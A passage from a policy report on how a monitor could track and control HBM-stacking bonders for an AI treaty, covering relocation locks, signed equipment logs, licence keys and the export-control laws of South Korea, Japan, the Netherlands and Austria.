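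A Mazak patent application by Mizukado, Hasegawa and colleagues (2008), *Displacement Detector and Machine Having Displacement Detector*, describes a detector that measures rotation, because loading a machine onto a lorry changes the direction it faces. Earlier detectors responded to vibration, so they could mistake an earthquake or the machine's own cutting for a move. When the mains power goes off, a small battery runs a gyro sensor. The detector adds up each small turn to get the machine's angle and records the largest and smallest angles reached. If the difference between them exceeds a preset threshold, it stores a signal that the machine has moved. When the owner next switches the machine on, the controller reads that signal and restricts operation until someone cancels it.

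The lock disables a moved machine automatically and without a network connection, so Mazak would probably learn of the move only if the owner asked for the code to restart the machine.

DMG MORI, another large maker, also uses the reset to check the machine's location. An authorised employee first registers the satellite coordinates of the intended site and the name of the colleague who will go there. The colleague then takes a satellite reading on site, and the machine starts only if the two sets of coordinates match, according to DMG MORI's *Export Control*.

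In a 2010 notice, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set out what a lock had to do to count under the country's export-control law. The maker had to guarantee that the machine would become unusable after any move from the floor where the buyer first installed it, even to another floor of the same building. The maker also had to control the password and get the exporter's consent before each reset. The exporter promised to check at that point that the buyer was keeping its pledge about how it would use the machine. In return, the buyer could move the machine within the same country without asking first, if the owner and user stayed the same.

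In March 2014 METI made detectors compulsory for some "stock sales", in which a distributor takes a controlled machine before it has a final customer. The rule allowed such sales to China and India, but it also covered places where makers had previously sold without detectors. CISTEC (2015), a Japanese body that advises industry on export controls, asked METI to exempt seven of those places, including Taiwan and Singapore. It complained that a detector made small lathes too expensive to compete, and that firms without a local service network had to send someone from Japan to enter the password. METI's 2025 reforms added another incentive by making machine tools with detectors eligible for a bulk export licence to some destinations.

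A bonder costs far more than a small lathe, so the price of a detector should matter less. Engineers also need to level and calibrate a bonder after a move, and they could check its location then. The lock would be useful against a state that moved declared bonders to an undeclared site, but it would not stop a state from making undeclared HBM stacks at a declared plant.

### What happened to machines that moved

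The makers also rely on owners to report changes. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a guide from the Japanese builders' association JMTBA, asks owners to consult the supplier before they move, sell or scrap a machine, or give it up in a merger or bankruptcy. Similar notices from owners of bonders would help a monitor explain why a machine with a known serial number had stopped needing parts.

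Many owners break the promises they make to Japanese exporters, and in 2021 JMTBA and CISTEC told METI that machine tools accounted for nearly all of these breaches. They asked METI not to count an unauthorised move as a breach if the lock had worked. The exporter would prove this with photographs of the whole machine, its serial number and the screen showing the lock. The request suggests that locks do stop machines in practice, though the letter includes no count of such cases. The associations argued that a locked machine poses no security risk because it cannot cut anything, but its new owner could still strip it for parts to keep other machines running.

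The evidence from Russia is less encouraging. StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) reports that METI found that more than 300 lathes made by the Japanese firm Tsugami had disappeared after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and that about 30 were in Russia. METI began investigating after Ukraine warned that Russian forces were using Japanese machine tools, according to Kyiv Independent's *Japan finds Russian military got banned machine tools through Chinese companies*. Neither account mentions whether the lathes had detectors, so the case does not prove that any lock failed. If they did have detectors, METI still needed a warning from another government before it investigated.

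StateWatch's reporters, posing as Russian buyers, also found a Chinese trader willing to supply lathes from Tsugami's Chinese factory without asking about the customer. A rule on exports from Japan might not cover those machines. DMG MORI applies its checks to machines built in China, India, Germany and the United States too, but DMG MORI (2024) disclosed that employees who remained in Moscow had sold 122 Russian-built machines without permission. The company said in the same statement that it was still extending its use of relocation devices, so some older machines presumably lack them. IStories, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that buyers in Russia have defeated location trackers on some machines.

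Yurchenko (2026), in *Investigation*, used leaked service records to identify more than 50 Russian defence companies with high-precision machinery from Germany, Switzerland and Sweden. A Russian firm, Galika-Service, had maintained the machines throughout the full-scale war. Western governments had therefore failed to cut these plants off from service, but the records show that a service company can know a lot about machines whose owners want to hide them.

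In April 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of 66 foreign machines at Russian arms plants and called for compulsory satellite trackers without which a machine would not run, visits by the maker to the declared site, and regulation of the second-hand market. It also wanted tighter limits on parts, fluids and software, and claimed that installed machines could not run for long without these supplies. Galika-Service's record suggests that such limits would have to cover independent service firms as well as the makers.

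### Remote disabling of ASML's machines

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC could disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan (South China Morning Post, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment if mainland China invades*). *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (NL Times, 2024) reports that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this after American officials privately raised concerns, and that TSMC had given the same assurance. ASML declined to comment when TNW (2024) asked about it.

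It is unclear what "disable" means here. TNW relays the claim that ASML could cause a shutdown through the software updates that the machines need during maintenance. If ASML can send a command that stops a machine at once, it has a true remote switch. If it has to wait for the next update, the machine could run until then, and an occupying army could refuse the update and keep using the machine for as long as it lasted. Evertiq's *ASML* points out that the machines need so many specialist technicians that they would stop anyway if those technicians left.

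The report is good evidence that two governments took the idea seriously and that ASML was willing to tell its own government that it could do it, but it is weak evidence about bonders. A lithography machine can cost more than €200 million and needs constant attention, whereas a TC bonder is far cheaper and needs much less. A bonder maker that wanted a remote switch would have to build one deliberately.

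### What a bonder records and where the data go

A TC bonder already measures much of what a monitor would want to know about its work. It tracks the temperature, force and height of the bond head to control each bond, and its controller can save these readings as traces. It can also count bonds, list alarms and store recipes, which are the settings for each product. If a bonder saved all three readings 1,000 times a second, at four bytes each, a six-second bond would produce 72 kilobytes of data. At that rate, the 15-machine line described earlier, which makes 100 million bonds a year, would produce about 7 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive.

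SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, publishes the standards for sending such data to the factory's own computers. SECS-II (standard E5) defines the messages, HSMS (E37) sets out how to send them over an ordinary network, and GEM (E30) sets out how the machine should behave. Under GEM, the factory's host computer can request readings, receive alarms and notices of events, copy recipes to and from the machine, and start or stop it. A newer family of standards, EDA or Interface A, handles larger streams of sensor data. Another standard, E10, defines categories for a machine's time, such as productive, standby and unscheduled downtime, so a plant can compare running hours across machines from different makers.

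This traffic normally stays inside the plant, and the standards do not require the owner to send any of it to the maker. If a bonder can be stopped over the network, the owner is usually the one who can stop it.

Makers get their data separately. A visiting engineer can copy the log, or the owner can send a file after a fault. The owner can also open a temporary connection through the plant's firewall to let specialists elsewhere examine the machine. According to McGuire's testimony, American toolmakers were giving some Chinese plants remote support until October 2022, so even very secretive plants have allowed some outside help.

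Plants have good reasons to keep their machines' connections to toolmakers few and short. In August 2018 a virus spread through TSMC's factories from a newly installed machine and disrupted production for about three days. Trend Micro's *実証実験によるCNCマシンの潜在的なセキュリティリスクの解明*, a security firm's study of machine tools, demonstrated attacks on their controllers and warned that connected factories are exposed to sabotage and data theft. A memory maker also has recipes that its rivals want and customers who object to sharing them. A monitor should therefore expect most bonders to be offline from their makers most of the time, even in plants with nothing to hide.

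### Remote support and licence keys at the bonder makers

There is little good evidence of how much remote access the leading makers have to their bonders. ASMPT says it supplies both hardware and software, and in 2018 it bought a majority of Critical Manufacturing, a Portuguese company whose software manages production lines. But software that a factory runs itself does not let ASMPT monitor the factory. Besi's user levels and Kulicke and Soffa's automatic recalibration work inside the machine, and Hanmi's announcements describe support from engineers near its customers. None of this rules out remote diagnostics, but it doesn't show that a maker could find or stop a bonder from its own offices.

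It is also unclear whether any of these makers uses licence keys that expire. A permanent key, which the maker issues once at installation, gives it no further hold over the machine. A key that the owner must renew would be a much stronger form of leverage than withholding parts. Suppose 100 bonders each needed a new key every 90 days, with the renewal dates spread evenly. If the maker stopped issuing keys, the number still running after *t* days would be

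100 × (1 − *t*/90).

Half the fleet would stop within 45 days, compared with 20 months to four years in the earlier model of parts and failures. This assumes that the owner cannot remove the check, but the Russian cases suggest that a determined owner sometimes can. The check would also create a new risk that a fault at the maker's office could shut down an honest owner's plant. The maker could reduce that risk by allowing a grace period, but this would also give a cheat more time.

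The maker would also learn from each request for a renewal key that someone still wanted to run a particular machine, but not where the machine was or what it was making.

### Location, running hours and product type

Location is the hardest fact to get from ordinary bonder data, because a bond count is the same wherever the machine stands. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes a method for AI chips that could in principle work for bonders. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures the delay before the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. That may be enough to show that a machine has not moved from Korea to a distant country, but it cannot distinguish a declared plant from an undeclared one in the next town. The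 bonder would also need a secure chip and an outside connection, which its owner would probably refuse. A visiting engineer could instead take a satellite position reading, which is slower but much more precise.

Running hours are easy to obtain if nobody has falsified the log. Bond counts are more useful, since a bonder can be switched on all day without producing anything.

The product is harder to identify because an owner can give a recipe any name, but the traces would be harder to disguise. When a bonder builds a stack, each die touches down higher than the last by the thickness of one die and its joint, perhaps 50 micrometres. The log for a twelve-layer HBM stack should therefore show a series of steps in contact height, whereas the log for joining a processor to its package should show only one. The difference would be useful because the same toolmaker often serves both markets. ASMPT,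 for example, reports orders from several memory makers for bonders for twelve-layer HBM4, and continuing orders from packaging contractors for bonders that attach processors. But ordinary stacked server memory would also produce a series of steps, though usually fewer, and the temperature trace would look different in a process like MR-MUF.

| Source of information | Location | Running hours or bonds | Product type | Does it exist? |
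|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation lock with a reset visit | Yes, at each reset | No | No | On machine tools; would probably have to be added to bonders |
| Data on the factory's computers | No | Yes, if the owner has not altered them | Partly, from recipes and traces | Yes, through the SEMI standards |
| Files and remote sessions with the maker | Sometimes | For the period they cover | Partly | Yes, if the owner agrees |
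| Renewable licence key | No | Only that someone wants to run the machine | No | Unclear for bonders |
| Signed log | No, unless it includes a location check | Yes | Partly, if it includes traces | Would have to be built in |
| Sealed recorder | Yes, if it also detects moves | Yes | Very little | Would have to be developed, but could fit old machines |

### Making a log trustworthy

A monitor cannot rely solely on logs that the owner provides, because the owner controls the computers that hold them. The owner could delete the records of a night's production or submit those of an idle machine. HSMS in its usual form does not prevent this, because it neither encrypts nor signs messages.

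A signed log would make such changes visible. The maker would build a security chip into the bonder with a secret key that the owner could not extract, and give the monitor a matching public key for checking signatures. Each new entry would include a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of everything before it:

*H*ₙ = hash(*H*ₙ₋₁, *R*ₙ),

where *R*ₙ is the latest record and *H*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. Changing or removing an old record would alter every later fingerprint. The chip would sign the latest one, along with a counter that can only go up, so that the owner could not present an old copy as current.

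Even a perfect signature proves only that the chip received certain data. The sensors and their wiring to the chip would also need protection, or the owner could supply false readings. The chip should sit on a separate part that rarely fails. At the failure rate assumed earlier, a fleet of 100 bonders would need about 20 new control boards a year. If the chip were on the control board, each replacement would break the chain of records and give a dishonest owner a plausible excuse for a gap. An inspector or trusted engineer should be present when anyone replaces the part that holds the chip.

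Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by fitting a separate, sealed recorder with its own battery to measure the current to the bond head's heater and count the pulses. In the film process, each bond needs one large pulse, so the recorder could count bonds without access to the recipe, which should make it easier for memory makers to accept. It could also include a motion detector like Mazak's. Inspectors could check the bond count against the number of worn nozzles.

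Someone would still have to visit the machine to check the seals. Avellar considers remote video a cheaper way to inspect chips but warns that an owner could stage the video or fake it with AI. Avellar also suggests that accredited private auditors could do the inspections, although the United States has no system yet for accrediting them. These auditors could also read bonder recorders, and treaty parties might trust the auditors more than engineers whose employer wants to keep selling to the plant.

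### Old machines and new ones

Makers could build signed logs, relocation locks and renewable keys into new bonders, which might soon outnumber the old ones. ASMPT forecasts that the TC bonder market will grow from about $760 million in 2025 to $1.6 billion in 2028. At a steady growth rate, sales would total about $1.7 billion in 2025–26 and $2.8 billion in 2027–28. If a treaty required the new features from the start of 2027, about 60% by value of the TC bonders sold from 2025 to 2028 would have them. ASMPT gains from optimistic forecasts, so the real share could be lower.

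A recorder would help only with machines that the owner was willing to present, and a state that intended to cheat would keep its older machines for the undeclared site and put the new ones where inspectors could see them. A software update could add some functions to an old bonder, but it could not make the log trustworthy, because the owner has had years of access to the hardware.

The monitor would therefore need a list of the bonders that makers had already sold, with their serial numbers and capabilities. Euromaidan Press' *Istories* (2024) quotes an analyst, Galeev, with a similar proposal for machine tools in Russia, which is that governments force makers to report on the equipment they supplied, including its monitoring functions and internet connections. A similar report on bonders would show which models can already produce useful logs and which machines an inspector would have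 to find in person.

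## Korea and Japan

Korean and Japanese firms hold most of the records a monitor would need to list the bonders already installed. Hanmi and SEMES dominate current sales, and Shinkawa and Toray sold many of the older machines. Getting the records depends on whether the two countries' trade ministries can license tools, parts and service, demand records from firms, and pass those records abroad. Both ministries could start licensing bonders fairly quickly. They have much less power over repairs, and neither has an obvious way to give a firm's service records to an international body without the firm's consent.

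### Licensing bonders in Korea

South Korea controls exports mainly through its *Foreign Trade Act* (2016 English text), which parliament has since amended. Article 19 requires the trade minister to designate "strategic items", and exporting one requires permission. The items appear in a ministerial notice, so the ministry can add a bonder without a new law.

Until recently the ministry could list only items that the international export-control regimes had agreed on. For most chipmaking tools, the relevant regime is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members include Russia and add items by consensus. In August 2024 parliament widened Article 19 to include "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, writing for the Washington think tank CSIS (2025), think this may let South Korea control items agreed on by only a smaller group of countries. An AI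 treaty, or a deal among the states where bonder makers are based, would presumably qualify.

South Korea's export control list probably doesn't cover bonders today. As of March 2025, the country had not followed Japan and the Netherlands in controlling chipmaking tools beyond the multilateral lists, which concentrate on machines for making wafers. A year later Hanmi was showing its 2.5D bonders at a trade fair in Shanghai, as ZDNet Korea reported, and preparing to ship some to China. Hanmi would be unlikely to do that if it expected the government to block the exports, but it is also possible that the bonders needed a licence and got one. An exporter can find out whether a particular model is controlled by asking the ministry for a ruling under Article 20.

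The ministry can also act through the catch-all rule in Article 19(3), which requires a licence for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The rule's last clause lets the minister announce further cases when the international situation changes. South Korea now requires catch-all licences for 1,402 items going to Russia, up from 57 in 2022, according to the law firm Yoon & Yang's note *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). The ministry could try to add bonders going to a particular country on the same basis, but it would have to explain how HBM stacks relate to weapons of mass destruction.

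Article 19(3) also lists warning signs for exporters, including a buyer who declines installation, maintenance or training. The owner of a secret packaging line might well decline them.

### Repairs and know-how

An export license for a machine does little to restrict an engineer who later travels abroad to repair it. The Korea Economic Institute of America (2026) traces this weakness to the Cold War, when governments designed export controls for equipment and technical documents that physically crossed borders.

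Controls on services can fill the gap, because they apply to what people do even if nothing they use is on a control list. One example is the rule that led American engineers to leave YMTC in October 2022, which rested on the claim that helping China to produce advanced chips could support weapons of mass destruction. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that American officials wrote at length about the link between chips and China's nuclear and missile programmes partly because many export-control powers apply only to such weapons.

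In CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, Allen and Goldston found that the allies they surveyed control services only when they contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and do not count chipmaking as contributing. South Korea and Japan therefore do not use these controls to stop an engineer from recalibrating a bonder.

South Korea doesn't appear to have changed this since. In their September 2026 note, Yoon & Yang still define the catch-all rule by weapons of mass destruction. They warn exporters that the controls cover software, blueprints and technical data, but don't mention repair work. The Japanese reforms that Allen and Goldston describe, up to early 2025, added goods to the control list and foreign organisations to a list of risky end users. Those reforms didn't change the rules on services, though Japan could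 have changed its policy later.

The Korean statute may give the ministry more power than it has used. Article 2 of the Foreign Trade Act defines trade to include any services specified by presidential decree, and the decree's list includes engineering services, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation. Article 11 lets the minister restrict trade in goods and those services to fulfil treaty obligations. If South Korea joined a treaty that banned servicing, the minister could argue that a notice under Article 11 was enough to stop engineers' visits. Hanmi could reply that it is a manufacturer and that the decree covers only firms in the business of engineering services. Parts and software would be easier to restrict, since a heater is plainly a good and the Act also covers electronic exports. Article 3 would require the government to restrict trade no more than necessary to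 achieve the treaty's purpose.

Both countries also require licenses to transfer controlled technology, which can include the knowledge needed to repair a machine. Under Article 19 of the Korean Act, a transfer from a Korean company to a foreign one can count as an export wherever it happens. If the ministry listed bonder technology, Hanmi might need permission to send a repair manual to its Taiwanese subsidiary. But once the subsidiary had the manual, its local engineers could use it without involving anyone in Korea.

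South Korea has a second law, for know-how, which aims to keep vital technologies from reaching foreign countries or companies without the government's knowledge, according to CSET's translation, *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023). A firm that holds one of 76 "national core technologies" must follow strict security rules and needs approval from the trade ministry to export the technology. The ministry also reviews foreign investment in the firm. The published list has included assembly methods for advanced DRAM, which would probably cover the stacking of HBM. It is less clear whether the list covers the design or repair of a bonder.

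An amendment that took effect on 3 June 2026 made the Act more relevant to toolmakers. Shin & Kim's *2025년 주요 판례 및 2026년 주요 개정 법령 정리* (2026) explains that the Act now also protects the "core strategic technologies" designated under a separate law on materials, parts and equipment. A bonder would fit naturally into that group if the government designated it. However, the amendment adds these technologies to the Act's general category of industrial technology, which is wider than the 76 core technologies, so it doesn't necessarily require approval to export them.

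This Act is probably South Korea's best existing means of withholding repair know-how, because it doesn't require a link to weapons. According to an industry report quoted by CSIS, South Korea has often used the Act to block transfers to mainland China that would have made Korean companies less competitive. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Response to RFI on U.S. EU Export Control Cooperation* (2022) adds that South Korea can limit technology exports on economic-security grounds when a firm invests abroad, which could matter if a bonder maker wanted to open a factory in China. But the Act could also obstruct a monitor, because a detailed service log might contain protected technology, and Hanmi might then need the ministry's approval to show it to a foreign inspector.

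Enforcement in South Korea has become more active, but penalties are often light. The law firm Yoon & Yang reports that customs officers found illegal exports of strategic items worth 243 billion won, roughly the price of 80 TC bonders, in the first five months of 2026. But according to Yulchon, another law firm, courts often impose suspended sentences or fines even when the unauthorised exports are large.

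### Could South Korea make Hanmi list its bonders in China?

A monitor might ask the South Korean government for a list of every Hanmi bonder in China, with the date of each machine's last service visit. Hanmi has about 320 customers worldwide, according to ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 3억불 수출의 탑 수상* (2025), and some of them probably buy only its other machines, such as those that cut and inspect finished packages. Hanmi should therefore be able to compile the list easily, and the obstacles to providing it are legal.

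The ministry might be able to assemble part of the list without asking Hanmi. Article 15 of the Foreign Trade Act lets the ministry obtain customs records from other agencies to build a national system of trade data. Customs records should show where each bonder that Hanmi exported from Korea first went, whether or not it needed a licence, but not later moves or resales.

Only Hanmi, or a subsidiary, would know the service dates. Article 24-2 requires exporters to keep documents about licences and rulings for five years, and lets the minister add other kinds of document by public notice. Such a notice could probably require Hanmi to keep its service logs. But bonders last much longer than five years. Hanmi has supplied TC bonders since at least 2017, so it may already have lawfully thrown away some early records.

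The ministry would also need the power to see the logs. The most likely source is Article 48, titled "Report, Inspection, etc." in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation. Powers like this normally exist to enforce the rest of a statute. An official checking a licensed export could reasonably ask where the machine is now, but if bonders don't need a licence, Hanmi could object that there is nothing to enforce.

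Article 9 suits a treaty monitor better, because it lets the minister ask companies for data needed to honour a treaty. But it doesn't let the minister order them to provide the data, and it applies only to a "treaty concerning trade". An AI treaty could meet that condition by including a chapter on trade in bonders. The 2026 amendment to the industrial-technology law also created an order to submit documents, but according to Shin & Kim it has the same content as the orders in Korea's intellectual-property laws, which courts use in lawsuits between companies.

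Passing the list to the monitor would be harder than obtaining it. Article 9 forbids officials to disclose a company's confidential information without the consent of whoever provided it. Article 27 sets the same rule for trade secrets that officials learn while controlling strategic exports. If Hanmi refused consent, the ministry might still be able to share totals, such as the number of bonders shipped to China each year, which are less likely to count as secrets. South Korea's constitution gives properly ratified treaties the force of domestic law, so a precise reporting clause in the treaty might override the secrecy rules. A cautious ministry would probably want a statute as well.

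None of these articles clearly covers records that exist only at a foreign subsidiary. That could be a serious gap for a toolmaker whose local offices do most of the repairs.

### Licensing bonders in Japan

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers goods in Article 48 and technology in Article 25. Article 48 lets Japan act alone when an export would obstruct international peace and security, so METI can list a bonder without an international agreement. According to CSIS, METI used this power in 2023 to control 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that were not on the multilateral lists. These were wafer-processing tools, such as deposition, etching and lithography machines, and did not include bonders. It is less clear whether the 21 items METI proposed to add in January 2025 included any.

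METI announced the first set of controls in March 2023 and began enforcing them in July. Buyers used this delay, and a longer one in the Netherlands, to stock up. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. If METI announced bonder controls four months ahead, customers could order spare parts in the meantime, which might keep their bonders running for years longer.

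Firms can also avoid export licensing by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals used in chipmaking. Japanese firms responded by legally moving production to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. A bonder maker could do the same with heaters. METI might be able to prevent this by controlling the heater's design under Article 25, but only if it acted before the subsidiary had the drawings.

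### Could Japan make Shinkawa list its bonders in China?

METI has an office that inspects exporters, and the Act lets the government demand reports about regulated transactions. Shinkawa would probably have to answer questions about any bonder it had exported under licence. If a bonder hadn't needed a licence, METI might have to show some connection with weapons before it could use its catch-all rule.

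Service visits are harder to cover. A repair that uses no controlled goods or technology generally falls outside both Article 25 and Article 48. METI could infer some visits from the spare parts Shinkawa exported, but the dates would be approximate, and it would miss repairs that used parts already in China.

The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 also lets ministers survey companies about the production, import, sale, purchase and storage of goods to find weak points in Japan's supply chains. METI could ask Shinkawa how many bonders it had sold and to whom. But companies only have to make an effort to answer, and the condition of a bonder in China has little to do with Japan's supply chains. Japanese officials also have a general duty of secrecy, so METI would probably need Shinkawa's consent or a new law to give the answers to a monitor.

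Conditions on export licences would be more useful for new machines, because neither Japan nor South Korea could add them to a sale it had never licensed. Japan's METI already gives machine-tool exporters easier terms if they fit relocation detectors and check the buyer's pledges before unlocking a machine. If METI put bonders on the control list, it could presumably make Shinkawa report each service visit as a condition of the licence. South Korea could try the same with Hanmi.

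The table separates what each ministry could do now about a list of bonders in China from what would need further action. The entries are judgements about how officials would probably read the laws, since neither ministry seems to have tried this with a bonder maker.

| Legal basis | South Korea and Hanmi | Japan and Shinkawa |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Consult customs records; ask for service dates; share Hanmi's data if it consents | Demand reports on licensed exports; inspect the exporter; survey sales, with no strong duty to answer |
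| A ministerial order or notice | List bonders, given some multilateral agreement; require Hanmi to keep service logs; attach reporting conditions to new licences | List bonders, alone if necessary; attach reporting conditions to new licences |
| A new statute | Compel a full list that includes unlicensed machines and subsidiaries' records; share it without consent | The same |

### Chemical-weapons laws as a model

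South Korea and Japan already require some private firms to supply data for an international monitor. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, including commercial plants. Under laws each country passed to implement the convention, firms report to their trade ministry, which prepares the country's declaration for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW can inspect declared plants. The convention also has detailed rules for protecting confidential information, which make it easier for companies to accept the system.

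A similar law for bonders would fill most of the gaps in the last row of the table. Once a year, each maker would send its ministry the model, serial number, last known site and last service date of every bonder it had sold. The law would let the ministry pass this list to the monitor despite the usual secrecy rules. Because the duty would apply to all bonder makers, whether or not their exports needed a licence, it would also cover machines sold before the treaty.

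The reporting threshold would have to be much stricter than it is for many chemicals. A plant making the least restricted group of chemicals on the convention's lists has to declare its production only above 30 tonnes a year. A similar exemption for small numbers of bonders would be risky, since even one slow machine could stack the memory for about 13,000 accelerators a year. The law should probably cover every TC bonder and hybrid bonder that can handle HBM.

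Bonder makers would also know less than chemical companies about what they were reporting. A chemical company mostly declares its own plant and can check the figures. Hanmi would declare machines that belong to other companies in other countries, and it might not have seen some of them for years. The law should therefore require a date for each location and a source, such as a service visit or a delivery note. It should punish a maker for hiding what it knows, but not for failing to discover that a customer had moved a machine. It should also make the parent company collect its subsidiaries' records wherever local law allows.

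Passing such a law would take time. South Korea's latest amendment to its industrial-technology law took effect six months after the government promulgated it, and parliament had to debate it first. In the meantime, toolmakers could lawfully discard old records. South Korea could reduce the loss by immediately using Article 24-2 to make Hanmi and SEMES keep their sales and service records, even before deciding who may see them.

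## The Netherlands and Austria

Korean and Japanese companies sell most of the TC bonders for HBM, but plants that move to hybrid bonding will probably depend more on two European firms. Besi, based in Duiven in the Netherlands, makes hybrid, TC and flip-chip bonders. EV Group, based in St. Florian in Austria, makes machines that bond whole wafers. Neither country appears to require an export licence for any of these machines. The Dutch government could impose a licence requirement within weeks, and EU law already gives both governments a fairly broad right to ask exporters about their sales. Both powers are much weaker over machines that Besi ships from its plants in Asia.

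### The two firms and a possible American owner

Besi has several home jurisdictions. The parent company is Dutch, but its flip-chip and TC bonders descend from those of Datacon, an Austrian firm that Besi bought in 2005. Besi still develops bonders at Datacon's old site in Tyrol. Another line of die bonders comes from Switzerland, which is outside the EU. Besi assembles many of its machines in Malaysia and also has a plant in China.

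Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports revenue of €591.3 million and orders of €685.0 million for 2025. Orders in the last quarter were double those of a year earlier. Each year of delay in controlling bonders would therefore let a growing number be exported without a licence.

American toolmakers have taken an interest in Besi. Applied Materials, its partner in hybrid bonding, bought 9% of the shares in April 2025 and became the largest shareholder. In March 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that Lam Research had held talks with Besi and that Applied Materials might also want to buy it (Vinn and Crowley, *BESI suscite l'intérêt de rachat*). Besi, which the article valued at €14 billion, said it intended to stay independent. In October, Applied Materials moved to double its stake (Euronews, *Dutch chip firm Besi jumps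 as Applied Materials moves to double stake*, 2026) to about 20% (Evertiq, *Applied Materials to increase strategic Investment in Besi*, 2026).

A full takeover of Besi would make the United States a home jurisdiction, but a 20% stake would not, because Besi's own board would still run the company. After a takeover, Besi's engineers might leave a customer on American orders as quickly as Applied Materials' engineers left Fujian Jinhua in 2018, and the Dutch government would have less say over the timing. A takeover would need a Dutch national-security review (Techzine, *American chip companies want to acquire Dutch BESI*). That review could help a monitor, since the government could presumably approve the sale on condition that Besi keep in the Netherlands a complete list of the machines it has installed.

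EV Group is a simpler case because it is a private company that builds its machines in Austria. Some of its machines bond whole wafers permanently, the method YMTC uses to make its memory, and others bond them temporarily. HBM producers use temporary bonding to attach a DRAM wafer to a stiff carrier so that the wafer does not break when they grind it down to about 50 micrometres. EV Group's customer list could therefore help a monitor find HBM plants, even though its machines do not build the stacks. The list would be incomplete because German and Japanese firms sell similar equipment.

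### Are bonders on the control lists?

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 requires a licence to export the items in its Annex I from the EU. The list is the same for every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. Article 9 also lets a member state add items of its own for reasons of public security or human rights.

The Netherlands used this power in June 2023 to control chipmaking equipment that the EU list did not cover. Ministers published the rule, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), in the Dutch official gazette and have since amended it several times. The version that took effect in November 2025 covers certain machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography and inspection (Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025)). It lists no TC, flip-chip, hybrid or wafer bonders.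 Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), a summary of the national lists that the European Commission published in July 2026, also mentions etching equipment on the Dutch list, but no bonding equipment. Austria did not contribute a list.

The EU list probably doesn't cover bonders either. Its older entries follow the Wassenaar list, which concentrates on making wafers. Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* gives a law firm's selection of the 2025 additions, which includes equipment for growing crystal layers, etching and extreme ultraviolet lithography. The latest update, in force since 20 November 2026, added more deposition, lithography and cleaning tools. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* describes no bonder among them.

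One Dutch export-control entry might apply to part of a hybrid-bonding line. It covers machines with several chambers or stations that remove oxides or contamination from surfaces by a dry process. Hybrid bonding needs extremely clean surfaces, and Besi and Applied Materials have developed a system, Kinex, that combines the steps of hybrid bonding. If such a system included a dry-cleaning station that fitted the entry's description, shipping the system from the Netherlands could require a licence, even though the bonder inside it would not.

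### How quickly the lists could change

The Dutch minister can add equipment by regulation, without a new act of parliament. In January 2025 the government published an expansion of the controls but delayed its start by eleven weeks, to 1 April, to give the industry time to prepare (Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025)). Shorter notice would limit stockpiling like that allowed by Japan's four-month delay in 2023.

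The minister would also need a reason based on public security. The explanatory note to the January regulation argues that advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to military systems, and that uncontrolled exports of the machines that make them affect international peace and stability. The same argument would apply to machines that package AI accelerators, without requiring a link to weapons of mass destruction.

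An EU-wide listing takes longer. The Commission can add an item only after the member states have accepted a commitment to control it, either in one of the international export-control regimes or through a treaty. In 2025 the member states confirmed commitments in May, and the list changed in November. In 2026 the process ran from April to November. An AI treaty that required controls on bonders could presumably provide the commitment, but the Commission's legal act would still take about half a year.

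Tools have also moved from the Dutch list to the EU one. Machines that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium one atomic layer at a time were on the Dutch list by April 2025 and reached the EU list in November 2026, at least 19 months later. During such a gap, an Austrian exporter would not automatically need a licence. But Article 10 of the EU regulation lets a member state require a licence for items on another member's published national list. If the Netherlands listed bonders, Austria could therefore require export licences for EV Group's machines, or Besi's Austrian ones, without drawing up its own list.

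### Parts, repairs and suspicious customers

A Dutch listing could cover much of what a bonder needs after it is sold. The entry for production equipment covers specially designed components, which would presumably include a heater made for one model of bonder. The regulation also controls some of the software and technology needed to use the listed machines, and EU export law counts maintenance and repair as part of use.

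The general notes to the EU list, which also apply to the Dutch one, exempt the minimum technology needed to install, operate, check or repair a machine whose export the government has authorised. Once the Netherlands had licensed a bonder, it could not easily stop Besi from sending basic repair instructions, but it could still refuse a licence for a replacement heater. Bonders sold before the listing would have no such authorisation, so the government might have more control over repair manuals for old machines than for new ones. Besi could argue that the exemption should also cover machines that were legal to sell without a licence.

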